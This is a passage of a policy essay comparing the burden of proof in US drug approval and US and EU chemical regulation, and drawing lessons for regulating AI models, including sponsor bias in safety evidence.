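| Since 1962 | Company shows that the drug is safe and works | The drug is not sold |

The requirement to show effectiveness gets most of the attention, but the change of default probably mattered as much. Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object in time, so delays at the agency put patients at risk from bad drugs. Afterwards, a drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it, so delays kept good drugs from patients instead.

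### What counts as substantial evidence

The 1962 amendments require "substantial evidence" that a drug works, a phrase American lawyers use for a fairly low standard of proof, weaker than "more likely than not". The amendments are much stricter about the kind of evidence, which has to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". According to Junod, the drug industry did not appreciate how demanding that requirement would be when it agreed to it. By 1970 the FDA's rules stated that "uncontrolled studies are not acceptable evidence".

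Patients often recover without treatment, or feel better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may see an improvement that isn't there. Researchers therefore compare patients who take the drug with a control group who don't. If they assign patients to the groups at random, and neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, any large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random assignment in a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948. Britain could not afford enough streptomycin for everyone, which made it easier to justify leaving some patients without it.

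A company usually tests a drug on animals first, and has to satisfy the FDA that it is reasonably safe to try on people. Phase 1 trials give it to perhaps 20 to 80 people, mainly to learn about side effects and doses. Phase 2 trials use up to a few hundred patients to test whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials involve several hundred to several thousand, so that the FDA can weigh the benefits against the risks. About one in six drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and the process takes eight years on average.

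Drug companies pay for the trials, and since 1992 they have also paid fees towards the FDA's review. Ethyl likewise funded nearly all the research on leaded petrol, but a drug company can't sell a drug until it produces the evidence. The FDA can also reject a badly designed trial, though company money may still bias the results.

### The review of drugs already on sale

The new rule also applied to drugs that the FDA had let through on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. About 4,000 of them were still on the market. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and from 1966 to 1969 the Academy's 30 panels of six experts examined about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

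A company that wanted a hearing before losing its approval had to produce positive results from at least two clinical studies. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests and granted none. Most companies lost on the burden of production because they lacked studies good enough to get them a hearing.

The FDA had finished 98% of the work by 1984. It concluded that about a third of the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective, and it removed more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations from the market. Some of these may have worked, because a drug counted as ineffective if its maker could not supply good evidence for it. Even so, doctors had prescribed many useless drugs for years without noticing, which suggests that experience alone, even with millions of patients, was a poor test of whether a drug worked.

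### Drug lag and the cost of waiting

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit study of the FDA. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, calls it the first serious one. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States before 1962, but only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. By his estimate, the 1962 amendments cost patients, on balance, about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines.

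Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs had reached British patients years before American ones. He called this the "drug lag".

Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too, so the amendments probably caused only part of the drop. Peltzman also thought that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs, which is hard to reconcile with what the FDA's review later found. Faster access also harmed some patients. Britain allowed practolol, a heart drug that the FDA never approved, and it damaged some patients' eyes.

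The lag may still have done harm, but much of it came from a shortage of reviewers, which money could fix. After companies began paying fees in 1992, the FDA committed to targets for finishing reviews, and it says the argument over delay then died down. The agency sped up reviews without taking the burden of proof back from companies or restoring automatic approval.

The cost of the trials is harder to reduce. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of an "orphan" drug to the years after 1962, when rigorous trials became expensive. Companies left drugs for rare diseases undeveloped because sales might never cover that expense. In such cases the burden of proof keeps a drug from patients even though the FDA never refused it. Congress eventually had to offer companies incentives to develop these drugs.

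### A different standard for each disease

In a typical trial, the FDA accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. The threshold formula suggests that the agency should accept a higher chance when rejecting a good drug would do more harm. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, worked this out for particular diseases. They used American data on death and disability to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a good one, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

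In the working-paper version, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, because the disease is usually fatal and had no good treatment. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than 2.5%. By these figures, the FDA was too cautious about drugs for pancreatic cancer and not cautious enough about drugs for prostate cancer.

A dying patient might well accept a threshold of 27.9%, but that threshold would probably attract worse drugs, because a company that tested four useless ones could expect to get about one approved. A regulator that relaxed its standard for an AI product would also have to consider whether doing so would attract worse products.

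### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

Merck then tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, this time against a placebo. Of 2,586 people in the trial, 46 taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

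Short trials would probably have missed this. At the rates in the second trial, 1,000 people taking Vioxx for three months would have had about four such events, compared with about two among 1,000 people taking a placebo. A difference that small could easily be chance, although three months is long enough to show that a painkiller relieves pain.

Approval also changed who bore the consequences of doubt. If the naproxen result had come before approval, Merck might have had to run another trial before it could sell Vioxx. Because it came afterwards, patients kept taking the drug while the experts argued.

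### Promised studies that arrive late

During the AIDS epidemic, patients who were likely to die within a few years pressed the FDA for earlier access to drugs. The agency's 1992 rules on accelerated approval let a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will benefit. The company usually has to run another trial after approval to confirm the benefit. More than one in ten new drug approvals since 1992 have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

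Accelerated approval is sensible when patients would die waiting, but it weakens the company's reason to finish the later trial, which can only confirm that a drug already on sale works or show that the company should stop selling it. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Results from a larger trial, reported in 2019, showed that it didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023.

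The bladder drug Elmiron reached the market on a similar promise. *FDA Approved — And Ineffective* reports that the second study took 18 years, and that patients taking Elmiron did no better than those taking a sugar pill. The drug stayed on sale anyway. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI rule that allows release in return for later studies could go further and make the permission expire if the studies don't arrive.

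### The evidence requirement in 2026

For decades the FDA generally wanted two well-controlled trials before approving a drug. A useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, but only a one in 1,600 chance of passing two. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a closely related disease. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study.

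In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that the agency would normally accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. In September leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

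FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from June, describes how companies can show that a drug works. The guidance is not binding, but the statute still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness. A company must also show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and a riskier drug may need stronger evidence of a larger benefit.

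How much one trial proves depends on how promising the drug was beforehand. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in one trial each, and a trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If 200 of the drugs work, the trials would pass 180 effective drugs and 20 ineffective ones. If only 50 work, the trials would pass 45 effective drugs and about 24 ineffective ones. The draft therefore warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for an unpromising drug, and allows a weaker result when other evidence is strong.

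Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that, under the draft, the FDA may have to justify any request for a second trial. The company would still have to prove that its drug works, but some of the burden would move back to the government without any change in the law.

### An FDA for AI

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017. Under his plan, a federal agency would classify algorithms by their potential for harm and keep the most dangerous off the market until their makers had shown the algorithms to be safe and effective. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency?* describes many similar proposals since. Supporters like how drug law treats evidence. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) points out that developers must prove their case at a series of "approval gates",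 and that the FDA has a legal right to see their trial results.

In 2024, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a leading history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted that simply copying drug approval would work for AI. They doubted it because the product is hard to define when several companies build, adapt and deploy a model, and because nobody knows the full range of harms to test for.

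A drug has a dose and a label listing its approved uses, and researchers can measure whether patients get better. A general-purpose AI model has too many uses for anyone to run a trial on each one. An AI regulator could instead choose a few severe dangers and require evidence on each. The FDA doesn't review every use of a drug either, since doctors can prescribe approved drugs off-label, for conditions not listed on the label. AI Now's *What Does the FDA Do?* suggests that the evidence required could also depend on where a company will use the system, since the FDA already varies its endpoints from drug to drug.

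Even for a known danger, researchers would usually measure a surrogate, such as the novices' success at laboratory tasks in the 153-person trial. They can check whether blood pressure predicts heart attacks because many people have heart attacks, but they have no comparable way to check whether laboratory success predicts epidemics.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether the systems work. A product's popularity, which developers might cite, doesn't show that it works, since Banbar's customers liked it too. Evidence of benefit would help a regulator decide how much risk to accept. It would help less than it does with drugs, though, because a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, while the victims of an engineered epidemic may never have used the model that helped to cause it.

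A model also changes after release, as its developer updates it or connects it to new tools. Drug law partly addresses this kind of change by requiring companies to get permission for new doses and uses. For medical devices, including those that use AI, a 2022 law lets a company agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it will make and how it will test them. This suits small, predictable updates but would not help much with a new frontier model whose abilities surprise its own developer. Such a model would also be obsolete before it finished eight years of trials.

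An AI model can also be dangerous before its release, because it could be stolen. Thalidomide was dangerous before approval too, and the rules that followed required companies to notify the FDA and give it safety data before testing a drug on people. *Certified Safe* proposes something similar for models that need very large amounts of computing power. A developer would need authorisation before training, which would include a check of its security. During training, the regulator would specify what the developer had to show, and the developer would plan the tests. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that reliable tests may be hard to create and that companies might use a model internally without permission.

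The lack of reliable tests is probably the biggest obstacle to demanding proof from AI developers. Hill published his trial 14 years before Congress required controlled studies, so drug companies had a good method to adopt. Many had not adopted it voluntarily. In 1951 one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. A legal requirement might similarly spread good practice among AI developers, but they don't yet have a method as good as Hill's. Until they do, the wording of the 1938 Act may suit AI better than a demand for proof. A developer would have to run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", and the regulator could refuse a model whose developer had skipped an obvious test.

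Opponents expect an approval system to do more harm than good. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks who would define "proven safe" and how long the proof would take. It warns that approval would delay benefits such as faster diagnosis, and argues that requiring it for tools that generate speech looks like unconstitutional censorship. The question about definitions is fair, but drug law doesn't demand perfect safety either. The constitutional objection seems stronger against a regulator that reviews a model's opinions than against one that tests whether the model can help someone make a virus.

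The danger of delay depends largely on the default, and a legislature could set different defaults for different models. If it gave the regulator enough staff to decide quickly, it could use the 1938 default for minor updates and the 1962 default for models with substantially greater abilities, although someone would still have to show which category each new model belonged to.

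## Products already in use: how chemical registration places the burden

After 1962, American drug companies had to show that medicines already on sale worked, and more than 1,000 products left the market as a result. By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left existing industrial chemicals on sale unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could show that they posed an "unreasonable risk". When EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use.

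The European Union started with a similar exemption, but in 2006 it set dates by which companies had to hand over data on their old chemicals or stop selling them. Anyone writing an AI law now must also choose between exempting existing models and setting deadlines for data on them, because companies already sell powerful models and people have downloaded others.

### Evidence of risk before any tests

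The 1976 Act let EPA order companies to test a chemical, but only after EPA had justified the tests. It had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. It also had to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary, and then issue a formal rule, which could take years. Evidence that a chemical may be dangerous usually comes from tests, so EPA often needed test results before it could order the tests. It could rely on production and exposure instead, but it had little information about exposure either.

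The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that in 26 years EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. At that pace, testing them all would have taken more than 8,000 years.

Scientists knew little even about the most heavily used chemicals. In 1998 EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It checked for six basic kinds of information that governments had agreed were necessary for a first assessment. Only 7% of the chemicals had all six, and 43% had none.

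The Act gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because they had to tell EPA immediately if they found a substantial risk. They generally didn't have to report favourable results, so EPA missed data that would have helped it recognise harmless chemicals.

New chemicals did get a limited review. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before it started manufacturing and submit any test results it already had. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, complained that the law required no minimum set of tests, and only about 15% of the notices included any health or safety tests. EPA filled the gaps by comparing each new molecule with similar ones that already had test results. In one 2001 study of polymers, these comparisons predicted harm to trout very well but were wrong about algae in roughly a quarter of cases. If EPA did nothing within the 90 days, the company could go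 ahead, as drug companies could before 1962.

Even this weak review led to some kind of action on more than 3,500 of about 32,000 new chemicals. Companies withdrew over 1,600 of them, sometimes because EPA had asked for tests that might cost more than the chemical would earn. Over the same period, EPA used its main power over existing chemicals to restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Withdrawing a notice is a much smaller step than banning a product, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But existing chemicals were surely not hundreds of times safer than new ones, so the law probably caused most of the gap.

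Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety a Sisyphean Journey*, add that the Act did not require EPA to review the chemicals already in use. An agency with a small budget, a heavy burden of proof and no deadline will probably put other work first.

### The court case over asbestos

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate, because everyone agreed that breathing it causes cancer. After ten years of work and a review of over 100 studies, EPA banned almost all asbestos products in 1989, in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to save between 148 and 202 lives over 13 years, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

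EPA needed only "substantial evidence", a fairly low standard, although the judges said Congress wanted them to check the evidence closely. The Act's harder requirement was that EPA use the "least burdensome" measure that would adequately reduce the risk. EPA therefore had to show that a ban would do this and that warning labels, workplace controls and the other milder options in the Act would not. It had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation, and had not calculated the effects of any measure in between.

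This requirement resembles the idea that a more costly restriction needs stronger evidence, but it is much harder to satisfy. A regulator weighing the cost of a ban against the harm it prevents makes one comparison, whereas under the asbestos ruling EPA had to analyse every milder option for every product. If an AI law contained the words "least burdensome", a developer could always suggest another filter that the regulator hadn't studied.

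The court also objected that EPA had refused to consider the dangers of asbestos substitutes. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that "a death is a death," whether asbestos or a substitute causes it. Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths the ban was supposed to prevent, but according to a study EPA had commissioned, asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. Making PVC pipe, another likely substitute, exposes workers to vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer.

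This part of the ruling seems sensible. The court said EPA had to respond once somebody produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, but did not have to test every substitute. That puts the burden of production on the manufacturers, who know the substitutes best and have a strong incentive to point out their faults.

The judges also objected to the cost. EPA's figures for the whole ban come to between $2 million and $5 million per life saved, but the cost was far higher for some products. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million per life. EPA replied that it had not counted lives saved after 2000, but this omission left out most of a delayed harm and weakened its case. The court wouldn't accept uncounted lives as a justification, and pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after EPA's calculation stopped.

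The court did let EPA ban new uses of asbestos and old products that companies had stopped making before the rule came out. Companies couldn't introduce new asbestos products, but they could keep selling most of the existing ones, which were the ones exposing people to asbestos. Rothschild (2024) reports that after this defeat EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the Act.

### What Congress changed in 2016

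In 2016 Congress rewrote the Act with support from both parties. It changed the default for new chemicals, much as it had for drugs in 1962. EPA must now reach a decision before manufacturing starts, and if it has too little information to judge the risk, it must impose restrictions until it gets more. Companies still don't have to submit a minimum set of tests.

For existing chemicals, Congress no longer requires EPA to find that a chemical may be dangerous before ordering the tests it needs for a review. EPA must keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way and generally finish each within about three years. It decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. If the risk is unreasonable, EPA considers costs when choosing a restriction, but it no longer has to choose the "least burdensome" one.

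| Law | Who has to get the data | If nobody acts on a new chemical | If nobody acts on an old chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1976 to 2016 | EPA, by justifying each demand for tests | Sold after 90 days | Stays on sale |
| US, since 2016 | EPA, with easier powers to order tests | Not sold | Stays on sale |
| EU, since 2007 | The company | Not sold | Sales stop at a deadline |

EPA still has the burden of proof for old chemicals, and they stay on sale in the meantime. Around 40,000 of the chemicals on EPA's list are in active use in the US. At twenty evaluations every three years, or about seven a year, EPA would need roughly 6,000 years to fully evaluate them all. Most of them probably don't need a full evaluation, but deciding that still requires enough information about each chemical.

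In March 2024, nearly 35 years after its first attempt to ban asbestos, EPA banned chrysotile, the only type that companies still imported. Later that spring it banned most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers whose fumes have killed people working in enclosed spaces. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had thrown out that first asbestos ban, struck down the methylene chloride rule.

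Bergeson (2026) reports in *The East Fork Decision* that the court also threw out EPA's underlying finding of unreasonable risk. The judges thought the agency had dismissed contrary information without adequate reasons and had not used the best available science. Bergeson, whose law firm advises chemical companies, expects the ruling to affect much of EPA's other work on chemicals. Congress had removed the requirement that defeated the asbestos ban, but EPA lost at an earlier step, on whether the risk was unreasonable, and the manufacturers never had to show that the solvent was safe.

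Congress may change the law again. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate to drop an overhaul that they thought would weaken the law. Aidala's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) describes how the Democrats won both houses in November. Their win probably makes that overhaul less likely.

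### "No data, no market"

From 1981, European law required tests on new chemicals sold in amounts as small as 10 kilograms a year. It exempted about 100,000 chemicals already on the market, which made up more than 99% of the total volume. A company could therefore avoid the tests by sticking with an old chemical, even if a new one might have been safer.

REACH, the EU regulation that replaced earlier EU rules on chemicals, took effect in 2007. One of its articles is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year has to register it and submit data on its properties. The more the company makes or imports, the more it has to find out about the chemical, because a higher tonnage usually means that more people come into contact with it.

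| Tonnes a year, per company | Deadline for most old chemicals | Examples of tests added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | May 2018 | Skin irritation, short-term harm to water fleas |
| 10 to 100 | May 2018 | A 28-day animal study, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | May 2013 | A 90-day animal study, harm to unborn animals |
| 1,000 or more | November 2010 | Further studies of reproduction and long-term effects |

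The staggered deadlines gave laboratories time to do the work and put the most widely used chemicals first. Known carcinogens had to meet the 2010 deadline even at one tonne a year. By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 chemicals.

Companies that sell the same chemical normally register it together and share the cost of the tests. Otherwise each would wait for a competitor to pay. Some American manufacturers refused to test chemicals voluntarily because, they said, foreign rivals would get the results for free.

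Registration imposes only a burden of production. Once a company has filed the data, it can sell the chemical, and an authority that wants to restrict it generally has to show an unacceptable risk. The burden of proof moves to the company only for a short list of especially dangerous chemicals. After a set date, nobody may use a listed chemical without permission, and the applicant has to justify the use. In 2009, GAO noted that the EU generally made companies provide health data, whereas American law made EPA demonstrate certain risks before it could demand tests.

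### What was in the files

A company could meet its deadline with a poor file. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checked every registration for completeness, but at first it relied largely on software that could detect whether a company had filled in a box, not whether the contents made sense. The law did not require ECHA to examine more than 5% of the files closely.

Two German government agencies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the Environment Agency, published a broader check in 2015. They examined 1,814 files for chemicals in the highest tonnage band, using a fixed series of questions on each of several requirements, such as data on reproductive harm and on how quickly the chemical breaks down. For each requirement, a file could pass, fail or be rated "complex", which usually meant that the company had replaced a standard test with an argument that needed closer study.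 The agencies found that 58% of the files failed at least one requirement.

The share of files with a failure makes the gaps sound worse than they are. If a file has eight required items and each has an independent one in ten chance of failing, 57% of files will contain a failure even though 90% of items are fine. A file with one gap also holds much more data than EPA could find in 1998 for most of America's high-volume chemicals. But the missing item may be the one that matters, and the gaps were often in expensive studies of harm to reproduction or development.

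In 2018 ECHA completed 286 checks of registration files and found that important safety information was missing in 211, or 74%. ECHA had picked many of those files because it suspected gaps, so the share among all files was probably lower. In 2020 the EU raised the share of files that ECHA had to check from 5% to 20%.

In practice, a company needed a file to sell a chemical, but a weak file was enough to keep selling while ECHA asked for more information. Delay therefore favoured the company, as it had under the American law. REACH still obtained far more data than that law did, because a company had to submit something and sign its name to it.

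The European Commission had planned to fix some of this. The changes under discussion included stronger compliance checks, according to European Outdoor Group, a trade association. An internal review board rejected the Commission's first draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would make no proposal, because companies needed certainty. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), a plan to make companies register polymers, the main ingredients of plastics, seems to have been dropped. The Commission could still demand more data on low-tonnage chemicals by amending the technical annexes. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that chemical industry groups welcomed the decision and campaigners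 opposed it.

### Whether the data were worth the cost

In 2003 the Commission expected registration and testing to cost companies about €2.3 billion over 11 years, or less than €80,000 for each of the roughly 30,000 chemicals it then had in mind. It also gave an illustrative estimate of €50 billion in health benefits over 30 years, based on an assumption, which nobody had measured, that the law would prevent about 0.1% of all disease. Most of the benefit would come only if somebody acted on the data. The tests also used a great many animals.

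The cost of testing still seems reasonable for widely used chemicals. A company that sells 1,000 tonnes of a chemical a year can usually afford to find out whether it harms unborn children. The case for requiring tests is weaker near the one-tonne threshold, where testing might cost more than the profit and companies might stop selling a useful chemical for that reason alone.

A harder problem arises when companies replace a tested chemical with a similar one that is less well studied. From January 2020 the EU restricted bisphenol A, which can interfere with hormones, in the heat-sensitive paper used for till receipts. Some manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a very similar molecule. In 2023 ECHA added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern, partly because of its effects on hormones.

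Tonnage bands can make this worse, because a substitute is first made in small quantities and so needs fewer tests, just when companies are deciding whether to adopt it. An old chemical with well-documented harms may look more dangerous than a new one that has barely been tested. The asbestos court was right to worry about substitutes, but its ruling left asbestos, a known carcinogen, on sale. Regulators can instead assess a family of similar chemicals together and presume that an untested member shares the family's hazards until its maker shows otherwise.

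Looking at chemicals one at a time also misses their combined risk. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) describes a proposal to count exposures together in a "risk cup", which can overflow even if every chemical stays within its own limit.

### Old models, open models and near-copies

Exempting existing products would do less damage with AI models that companies run on their own computers than it did with chemicals. Asbestos stayed in use for a century, but companies usually replace a model within a few years. The exemption would end when the model was replaced, provided the law treated a major update as a new product. Otherwise a developer could change almost everything about a model and keep the exemption by keeping the old name. An exemption also gives companies a reason to rush out a release before the law takes effect.

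A deadline like those in REACH would deal with both problems. There are far fewer frontier models than chemicals, so a regulator could require a safety case for every model still on sale within, say, a year, beginning with the most capable. It could also read every safety case instead of checking 5% of them. A developer that missed the deadline would have to withdraw its model, without the regulator having to prove anything first.

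Regulators cannot use a deadline to withdraw an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. The developer can take down its own copy, but other copies remain, much as a ban on selling asbestos leaves the asbestos already in walls. A regulator can still restrict companies that sell access to the model. It can also require tests, which would help people who defend hospitals or computer networks by showing what attackers can already do. But a developer that refused would have little to lose beyond a fine. For open-weight models, a duty to supply evidence therefore has to apply before release to prevent harm.

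Some AI laws use computing power or revenue as a threshold, much as REACH uses tonnage. But tonnage roughly tracks how many people come into contact with a chemical, while the computing power used to train a model roughly tracks what it can do. For diffuse harms, such as bad advice from a model, the number of users is a closer equivalent to tonnage. Whichever measure a law uses, some dangerous products will fall below the threshold, especially as developers learn to train capable models more cheaply. REACH made an exception to its tonnage thresholds for known carcinogens, and an AI law could likewise apply its strictest duties to a small model once tests had found a dangerous capability.

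Near-copies of AI models raise the same problem as bisphenol S, a close substitute for bisphenol A. A company can take a model that somebody has already assessed, train it a little more and sell it under its own name. Repeating every test would be wasteful, and REACH offers two ways to avoid it. Companies building on the same model could share the cost of one file, and each could rely on the original results where its changes made no difference. Chemical companies may similarly fill gaps with data on a similar substance, but ECHA has often rejected their arguments that the two substances were similar enough.

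For AI, even a small change can matter. The language models that researchers tuned to sound warm made many more errors but scored about as well as before on standard tests. A company that relied on the original model's file or repeated only the standard tests would have missed the extra errors. The law could presume that the old results still hold for the parts of the model's behaviour that a change was unlikely to affect, and require new evidence for the rest. The company that made the change should have to show which parts were unlikely to be affected, since it knows what it did to the model. If the change could have weakened the safeguards against misuse, the company would have to test those safeguards again before selling its version.

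## Judging safety evidence that the developer paid for

A developer that has to show its model is safe will usually run the tests itself or pay someone else to. Ethyl was in much the same position when it funded the Kettering Laboratory's research on lead. Studies of research on tobacco, chemicals and medicines have measured how closely results follow the sponsor's interests, and have identified many of the ways this happens.

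### How often results favour the sponsor

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero analyzed 106 review articles on passive smoking in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The gap remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, date and peer-review status. The companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger rather than changing anyone's mind, but regulators would have received the same lopsided reviews either way.

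Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes (2005) found an even starker split by funding source in research on bisphenol A, which the EU later restricted in till receipts. They counted 115 animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 funded by governments, 94 reported significant effects, while none of the 11 funded by industry did.

The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show which group was right. Vom Saal had done much of the low-dose research himself, and journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. Official bodies still disagree. In 2018 FDA scientists reported few clear effects at low doses, while in 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000.

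The largest body of evidence concerns medicine. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has pooled studies that compare industry-funded trials with others. Its 2012 review of 48 such studies found that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a treatment, about 66 out of 100 sponsored ones would. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that sponsored studies were also less likely to find harms. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that Cochrane's 2017 update, which covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, had similar results.

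*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Both figures are probably high because researchers cite successes more often and companies rarely pay for a big trial unless earlier ones went well.

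Some studies do not find this pattern, which researchers call the funding effect. Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found it and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of probiotics and similar additives in infant formula. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding. Positive conclusions were therefore about 1.26 times as common in the industry-sponsored trials, which is close to Cochrane's figure, and 11 trials are too few to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

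### How a careful study can still favour its sponsor

The epidemiologist David Michaels ran the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, under President Obama. He writes in *Mercenary Science* that researchers on sponsored studies who hope for more funding make many small choices, perhaps without noticing, and that each can nudge the result even if nobody rigged the study.

A developer that pays for a study can choose what to compare its product with. Merck tested Vioxx against naproxen, with no placebo group, so academic cardiologists whom Merck was paying could attribute the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the heart. For that to be true, naproxen would have had to more than halve the risk of heart attacks, which no known drug comes close to doing. An AI developer can similarly make a new model look harmless by comparing it with a competitor's dangerous one.

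Researchers also choose what to measure and in which subjects. Some industry-funded bisphenol A studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates.

Sponsors can also leave results unpublished. Erick Turner and colleagues could measure this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) because companies had to register their trials with the FDA. The agency considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Doctors who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive.

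Suppose an AI safety test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. If a model seemed equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is safe to 90%. But a developer that runs five independent tests of this kind and reports only the best result will get a pass for a dangerous model 41% of the time. Someone who sees that pass and knows five tests were run should put the probability that the model is safe at about 71%, while someone who doesn't know about the other four would still put it at 90%.

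When a developer controls access, it can be impossible even to measure the bias. The manufacturer KCI sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials of vacuum dressings for wounds. *Negative pressure wound therapy* concludes that the available data are insufficient to tell whether sponsorship affected the field.

### Manufactured doubt

The methods above make a product look better than it is, but a company can also try to make the evidence against its product look weaker. Michaels quotes a memo in which a tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." Michaels argues that many other industries have since hired specialised consulting firms to create the same kind of doubt.

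In 2000 advisers to the US National Toxicology Program considered listing talc contaminated with asbestos-like fibres as a cause of cancer. Johnson & Johnson and other companies hired consultants to question the studies, and an internal memo about the campaign included the line "Time to come up with more confusion!" The programme dropped the proposal in 2005. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson recalled 33,000 bottles of baby powder after the FDA found asbestos in a sample.

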